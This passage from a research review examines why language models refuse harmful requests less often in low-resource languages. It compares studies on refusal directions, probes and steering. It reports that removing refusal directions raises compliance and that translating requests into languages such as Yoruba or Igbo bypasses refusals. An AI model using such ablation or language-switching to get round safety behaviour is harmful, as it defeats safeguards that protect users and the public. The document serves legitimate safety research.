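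Ivanova also ran the removal test with directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik, and concluded that they did not reliably affect refusals in any language. The Bashkir results support this. Removing that direction hardly changed compliance in English and lowered it in Bashkir itself, although removing a refusal direction should raise compliance. But the conclusion understates the effect of the Tajik direction, whose removal raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English.

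Ivanova's own measure of these effects divides the rise in compliance by the room left for it to rise:

Δ = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

The correction is sensible because a rate that starts at 92% can't rise much. For the Tajik direction in Belarusian, the corrected score is (0.72 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.63. The Belarusian direction scores only 0.13 in Bashkir, yet Ivanova describes Belarusian as a source that transfers broadly. So the Tajik direction seems to contain part of whatever controls refusals in Belarusian and English, along with much else.

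The method that Ivanova repeated is unlikely to produce a clean refusal direction for Tajik. It discards harmful requests that the model is very unlikely to refuse, and the model refuses 8% of harmful Tajik requests, so few may remain to average. A poor estimate of the Tajik direction is therefore weak evidence that Tajik has its own refusal mechanism. It could equally mean that Tajik requests seldom trigger the one mechanism the model has. The partial success of the English direction favours this second reading, because adding it would have done nothing if the model had no means of refusing a Tajik request.

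Ivanova tested one model and used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations. This check works reasonably well for Belarusian, which is close to Russian, and Tajik, which is close to Farsi. Ivanova is least confident about Bashkir.

### The English signal in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim against a shared refusal mechanism. The team built a dataset called LoDNA by translating an English set of harmful questions into Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected each translation, then wrote a second version that expresses the same harm in a way natural to their community.

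The researchers measured how much of the English direction appears in each language:

retained share = (*r*(English) · *r*(L)) ÷ (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

In the two-number example, language A would retain (3 × 1.5 + 4 × 2) ÷ 25, or 50%, and language B would retain 0%. A negative share means that the difference between harmful and harmless requests in that language points partly against the English direction. The shares given here are for the literal translations, at layer 16 of each model.

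| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve shares are below 10%, and half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama. When native speakers read the answers, Llama also refused Swahili requests somewhat better than the other models did. Swahili retained nothing in Mistral or Qwen2.5, so the result depends on how a developer trained a model as well as on the language.

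Within each language, the localised and literal requests produced nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. The cultural content of the requests therefore explains little of the difference between Hausa and English in these models.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models have no universal representation of harm that covers all languages, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim, for reasons they partly acknowledge. They compared activations without changing them, so they did not test whether the English direction would affect refusals in Hausa. Ivanova's Bashkir results show that the English direction can have a sizeable effect even where the angle suggests no connection. Oppong and colleagues also measured refusal as the probability that each model would begin its answer with one of several standard phrases, which averaged about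 1%. A model that refuses in other words, or in another language, would score low on this measure. These models also split Amharic script into many small fragments, which may distort the activations for reasons unrelated to safety.

### How both sets of results can be right

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. Wang and colleagues mostly studied languages such as German, Thai and Korean, while Ivanova and Oppong and colleagues chose languages with far less text. Belarusian falls between the two groups in its refusals, its separation and its response to the English direction. This looks like a gradient, in which languages share more of the mechanism when the model has learned them better or has had more safety training in them. The studies can't separate these two explanations, because the languages a model has learned best are usually also the ones with the most safety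 training.

The measures also differ. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a direction, whereas the retained share falls when the direction is shorter, meaning that the language separates harmful from harmless requests less strongly. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between the English direction and those of Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. But the English direction was 37.4 units long and the others only 22 to 25, so their retained shares would be about 53% to 60%, even though the directions nearly coincide. Length cannot explain most of the African results, because every cosine similarity in that study except Swahili's in Llama was between −0.15 and 0.15, which means the directions were nearly perpendicular to the English one.

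The similarity between languages also depends on which layer is compared. In Ivanova's model, the Bashkir direction was most like the English one five to ten layers after the layer used for the comparison, and the Tajik direction five to ten layers before it. Both languages had a signal related to refusal, but at different layers from the English one. The main figures from Oppong and colleagues come from a single layer, the same one for every model and language, so they could miss such a signal too.

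Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, give a reason to expect this. They studied the same three models as in Wang and colleagues' table above, in eight languages with moderate or large amounts of text. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many separate features, to find the features that best predicted harmful or safe answers in each language. Languages shared the most features in the middle layers, but the features predicted the answers best in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the late safety features also resembled the features that identify the language of a request. In Gemma, the two kinds of features were mostly distinct. Researchers who examine Llama's middle layers will therefore find more sharing than those who examine its late layers.

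Sarvam-30B shows the same change between its middle and last layers. A simple classifier identified a request's language, out of six, 99.6% of the time from an early layer, 40% of the time from the middle and 96% of the time from the last layer, so the middle layers discard much of what distinguishes the languages. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small networks and sends each piece of text to a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts per layer whose use best tracked whether a request was harmful. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in the middle of the model, but at most two in the last layer, about what chance would produce. They found the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English.

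These findings suggest that languages share the middle of the process more than the end. A model may represent harmful requests in much the same way in English and Bengali but use largely different parts to produce the refusal. Kompella and Mahajan offer the split between experts only as a possible cause of the safety gap, because they have not shown that merging the experts would close the gap.

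It is also unclear what the refusal direction represents. Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Oppong and colleagues all calculate it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could reflect recognition of harm as easily as the decision to refuse. Recognition does not always lead to refusal, since Aziz and colleagues found that harm remained detectable in languages where the models did not refuse.

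A partly shared mechanism would explain why safety examples in English or a few other languages often protect languages that have none. This protection should also be weakest in the languages the model connects least well to English, such as Swahili, where Shin and Hwang's English layers failed, and Hausa and Zulu, where Apertus improved least. More text or safety examples in those languages might strengthen the connection.

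### Whether sharing grows with scale

On the scale view, larger models should share more of the mechanism between languages, but none of these studies tests this. Wang and colleagues included models of several sizes only to check that their result held generally. Most of the other work uses models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Oppong and colleagues say that larger models might behave differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues had 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models trained on the same examples, which would suit this test well, but they measured only the models' answers.

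Li and colleagues trained two sizes of the multilingual model BLOOM on the same English data. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 45.6% to 6.3% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 14.5% in the 7.1-billion-parameter model. English training therefore carried over less well in the larger model. The researchers think this is likely because they updated every parameter of the smaller model but under 2% of the larger one's.

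Wang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and Ivanova tested the 14-billion-parameter version with the same method, so the two studies can be roughly compared.

| Qwen2.5 | Complied, English | Complied, Yoruba | Separation, English | Separation, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 9.6% | 74.0% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 4.9% | 61.5% | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The larger model complied less often in both languages. The gap between the two compliance rates narrowed from 64 percentage points to 57, while their ratio rose from about 8 to about 13. The larger model separated harmful from harmless Yoruba requests less well, which is the opposite of what the scale view predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because the separation scores come from different layers of two different models.

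A proper test would use models of several sizes from one release. For each language and model size, it would measure the angle between that language's refusal direction and the English one in every layer, how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, and how much the English direction changes refusals in that language. If all three measures moved towards their English values in Tajik or Hausa as the models grew, with no change in the training data, the scale view would have support that it now lacks.

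## Whether models recognise harm in low-resource languages but fail to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, the answer alone may not show why the model failed to refuse. The cause may be a recognition failure, where nothing in the model's activations marks the request as harmful, or an action failure, where the activations mark it as harmful but the model still doesn't refuse.

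Failing to recognise harm and failing to refuse after recognising it need different remedies. A model that doesn't recognise harm in Khmer needs to understand the language better, which more Khmer text or a more capable model might achieve. Training it only on Khmer refusals might teach it little more than which phrases to avoid. A model that recognises the harm but doesn't refuse already understands enough, so a few safety examples might be sufficient. A larger model could read Khmer perfectly and still answer harmful requests. These two failures match the three views only loosely, though, because better understanding might also strengthen whatever signal triggers a refusal.

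Models can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, at least in English. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the whole input, which includes the markers that chat models add after the request. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the earlier position and those for answered requests at the later one.

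The researchers then added a question asking the model to reply "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Pushing a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same push makes models refuse harmless requests. So a model can be made to refuse a request without judging it harmful.

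### Refusals disappear while harm stays detectable

Aziz and colleagues looked for the same split in three models across 23 languages. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, mostly machine-translated from English. An automatic judge classified each answer as a refusal or not.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
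|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The last column shows whether a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, a difference of only 3.7 percentage points.

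To examine what the models represented internally, the researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined, using the same method other teams use to calculate the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the middle layers cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction helps produce refusals there.

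Each request's score is how far its activation lies along the direction. The AUC ("area under the curve"), a standard measure of how well such scores separate two groups, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5.

The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including several in which the models rarely refused. This counts against Wang and colleagues' explanation that harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated outside English. But in all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

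### How a threshold can miss requests that the model ranks correctly

A downward shift can stop refusals even if the ranking survives. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's score is above 5, and that eight requests in each of two languages get these invented scores:

| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
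| Low-resource language | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.94 | 1 of 4 |

Four harmful and four harmless requests make 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. In the low-resource language, the harmful request has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUC is 15 ÷ 16, or 0.94. Yet the model refuses only one of the four harmful requests. A threshold of 3.2 would make it refuse three of them and still answer every harmless request. A threshold of 2.2 would make it refuse all four, but also one harmless request.

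Real models may not have one sharp threshold, but the example shows why two studies can seem to disagree about the same activations. Oppong and colleagues trained a classifier on English activations and found that it often gave harmful requests in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. They interpreted this as a failure to transfer across languages. A downward shift in the classifier's scores would also lower those probabilities, even if harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones.

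### Recalibrating with 32 examples

If the scores have only shifted, a developer should be able to correct the shift with very little data. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that detects harmful requests using ten related directions, all taken from high-resource languages. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, by an amount based on typical scores in high-resource languages. Otherwise, the system removes the direction. The model's parameters don't change.

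They tried the classifier with examples from high-resource languages only, then with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples added in the language to be protected. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 32 examples of each kind |
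|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the same examples, two earlier methods of steering activations, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8. Both are weak baselines, since the models scored 34.0 with no intervention. AdaSteer did badly because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests. The repair's gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is a better measure of how well it works. The repair raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, still well below the 87.9% in high-resource languages, and refusals of harmless requests from about 10% to 12.7%.

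Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement without any examples in the target language, which counts against the view that each language needs its own safety data. The view holds for Llama, which got worse without such examples and improved in all six languages with them. However, the amount of data was tiny compared with a normal safety dataset.

Gemma's classifier worked about as well in a low-resource language when the extra examples came from a different one, with an average F1 of 0.91 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in both cases. For Llama, using examples from a different language lowered the average from 0.80 to 0.63. Aziz and colleagues do not know why Llama differs, and they found no consistent pattern by language family or script.

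The failures that remained after the repair also differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still didn't refuse, so a better classifier would fix most of these failures. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of the unrefused harmful requests, but the model still didn't refuse them after the system added the direction. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but 52% of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused, which a badly placed threshold can't explain.

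### No refusal does not always mean a harmful answer

The judge's scoring may be part of the explanation. As in Ivanova's study, the judge counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so a model that writes nonsense in Amharic appears to answer harmful requests.

Aziz and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless requests, partly to rule out a general decline in following instructions, but this measurement can't rule it out. Nonsense in reply to a harmless request also counts as a non-refusal, so a model that could barely write Amharic would show the same pattern they found, with few refusals of either harmful or harmless requests. Native speakers who read answers for Oppong and colleagues reported severe script corruption when Qwen2.5 wrote in Amharic. Adding a direction will not make such a model write a proper refusal. The same readers also found a coherent Swahili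 answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, so nonsense can't account for every missing refusal.

Studies that judge the content of answers find far fewer failures than studies that count refusals. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and found 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%), compared with none to 75 requests in English. Aziz and colleagues' figures for the same model imply that it failed to refuse 33% of harmful requests in Hindi, 61% in Swahili and 79% in Yoruba. The requests differed, and the smaller study used a judge with only 1 billion parameters, but a difference this large suggests that many of the non-refusals were of little use.

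Some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been good answers. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma 2 refused only 14.9% of the Indonesian prompts that Azmi and colleagues had collected. Azmi and colleagues had judged just 5.2% of Gemma 2's answers to their main test unsafe. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of prompts, but Gemma 2 must often have replied safely without refusing, perhaps by correcting a false claim or advising caution. The repair raised its refusal rate on these prompts to 88.7%, which is not clearly an improvement.

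None of this affects the AUC results, because they compare activations with the requests' original labels and don't depend on the answers. But it does make the action failure look larger than it probably is.

### Languages that the models know even less well

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied 18 languages in four tiers, including some with less text than most of the languages above. They took 385 harmful requests and made a harmless version of each by replacing only the harmful phrases, so each pair has nearly the same wording and length. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

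With plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the top tier, which includes Spanish and Chinese. It failed to refuse 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. In Swahili, one tier higher, Qwen failed to refuse 96% and Aya 95%. These rates again count anything other than a refusal as a failure. The researchers removed incoherent answers, but their filter checked only the language, characters and length, so it would miss fluent nonsense.

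They then trained a probe in each language, which is a simple classifier that labels requests as harmful or harmless from the model's activations. In the top three tiers, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. The third tier includes Swahili, so the models encoded a usable difference between harmful and harmless Swahili requests, yet they answered most of the harmful ones. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models.

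Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the reason models fail to refuse changes as data for a language gets scarcer. In the third tier, models have a signal of harm, but it is too weak, or points too far from the refusal direction, to trigger a refusal. In the lowest tier, the signal is no longer reliable. If so, a little safety data might fix refusal in Swahili, while Yoruba and Zulu would need more text or a more capable model first. This would also fit Shen and colleagues' failure to teach Llama 2 to refuse in Kamba.

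The evidence for a breakdown in Yoruba and Zulu is not conclusive, however. Ifebi and colleagues read the activations at the end of the whole input, a position that Zhao and colleagues link more to refusing than to recognising harm. At that position, the late layers mostly prepare the next word. If a model is about to answer harmful and harmless Yoruba requests in the same way, its late-layer activations for them will be similar, even if an earlier layer represented the harm. The evidence is clearer for Guaraní, where harmful and harmless requests overlapped almost completely in every layer of every model.

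Results for Yoruba also depend heavily on the choice of test. Aziz and colleagues detected harmful requests in Yoruba well above chance using a direction derived entirely from other languages, whereas Ifebi and colleagues trained probes on Yoruba itself and got near-chance results in the late layers. The two studies used different layers and compared the harmful requests with very different sets of harmless ones.

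### Recognising harm or recognising a subject

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Telling a request about weapons from one about punctuation requires no understanding of harm. Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this is why harm seemed so easy to detect.

They trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages. One test resembled that of Aziz and colleagues. The other used XSTest, in which safe questions share wording with dangerous ones, as when someone asks how to kill a computer process. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B in six of the ten languages (the nine plus English).

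| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Look-alike harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the harder test, most of the separation remains in Hindi, but it drops nearly to chance in Amharic. Aya Expanse gave almost the same results. On the easy test, request length alone, without activations, gave an AUC of 0.69.

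The harder test is also more difficult to translate, since a single mistranslated word can turn a dangerous question into a safe one. To check the translations, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions were about equally close to the originals, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Translation errors are therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop in Telugu, though the check compares strings of letters and could miss a single wrong word that makes a request safe. Amharic had both the worst translations and the biggest drop.

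Nine languages are also too few to show which property of a language is responsible. Models split Telugu and Amharic words into many more fragments than Spanish words, and once the researchers controlled for this, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant. The two tests also used different harmful requests and different layers, so the harmless requests were not the only difference between them.

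Some of the problem exists in English too. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on the usual broad contrast, then tested them on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The AUC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. Thresholds that had worked on the broad data wrongly flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the main set of pairs. When Schwarz retrained the probes on such pairs for three of the models, the probes could separate the two kinds of request, so those models did contain the information, but training on the broad contrast had not isolated it.

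For Swahili or Amharic, "harm stays detectable" may therefore mean only that the model can tell a request about fraud or explosives from one about recipes. That would still be enough to refuse blatant requests, and a shifted threshold could explain why the model doesn't. But to refuse a harmful question while answering a harmless one on a similar topic, the model would need a better grasp of the language, which 32 examples are unlikely to provide.

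### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can also detect information that does not affect the model's behaviour. An activation reflects nearly everything about a request, including its length and script, and a probe will use any of this that improves its predictions. Oppong and colleagues found a possible example in Mistral, where an English probe gave harmful Swahili requests a fairly high probability of being unsafe, although the Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one.

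Researchers can also test the harmfulness signal by changing it, as with the refusal direction. When Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to Qwen's activations, the model refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but they had to add it more strongly than in high-resource languages, as expected if the signal was weaker to begin with. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering based only on English activations also restored refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, though not in every combination of model and language.

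These experiments show that the model can still refuse once the signal is strong enough, but not that it had recognised the harm by itself, because a strong enough signal makes models refuse harmless requests as well. In Aziz and colleagues' repair, an added classifier decides which requests get the stronger signal, so the classifier is partly responsible for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

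Kompella and Mahajan avoided this problem by testing harmful requests in Indian languages that Sarvam-30B had answered, along with harmless counterparts of such requests. For both kinds, they shifted the model's activations by the same amount along the harmfulness direction. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests but only 4% of the harmless ones. A shift of the same size in a random direction led it to refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Since both kinds got the same shift, the model must already have represented them differently. The sample was small, so the true rate behind the 65% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

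The push worked only when the researchers repeated it for every word the model generated. When they applied it only once, its effect faded within about two layers. They also found that the change in activations that accompanies a refusal is almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Recognising harm and refusing are therefore separate operations in this model, as Zhao and colleagues found in English.

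One component in the model's last layer was also suppressing refusals. When its output was halved, 54% of the missing refusals returned, and the model wrongly refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Ifebi and colleagues found no sign of such suppression in their smaller models, but they measured activations without changing them.

Sarvam-30B provides the best evidence so far that a model can recognise harm but fail to refuse. But the Indian languages tested include Hindi and Bengali, which have far more text than Zulu or Guaraní. No one has run the same test in a language where it is unclear whether the model recognises harm.

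### What larger models get wrong

If size mainly improves understanding, larger models should have fewer recognition failures, but their action failures could remain.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* directly tests whether models understand harmful requests. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the harmful goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in lower-resource languages such as Igbo and Lao. Larger open models and commercial models identified 60.1% to 94.7%.

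Despite this understanding, the commercial models often did not refuse harmful requests. Each request asked the model to use a particular web page, so the first step was either to fetch the page or to refuse. Four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so the increase in Igbo was specific to harmful requests.

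The models' subsequent answers were also worse. For requests where each model had fetched the page in English, the researchers compared its answers across languages.

| Models | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, six other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 14 billion parameters | 68.9% | 52.5% to 67.4% |
| 27 to 31 billion parameters | 56.6% | 62.4% to 76.4% |
| Commercial | 45.2% | 66.0% to 83.9% |

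The small models gave fewer harmful answers outside English, mainly because they misunderstood the requests. The commercial models understood more and gave more harmful answers. Greater capability seems to have replaced misunderstandings with harmful answers, at least in this setting, where the web page itself supplied the harmful material.

A model can understand what a request is for without recognising it as harmful, and outsiders cannot check for this in commercial models because they cannot examine the activations. The groups of models also differ in many ways besides size, including their safety training. But if the pattern holds, Igbo safety examples may help a capable model more than a small one, because the capable model understands enough Igbo both to give harmful answers and to learn from a refusal.
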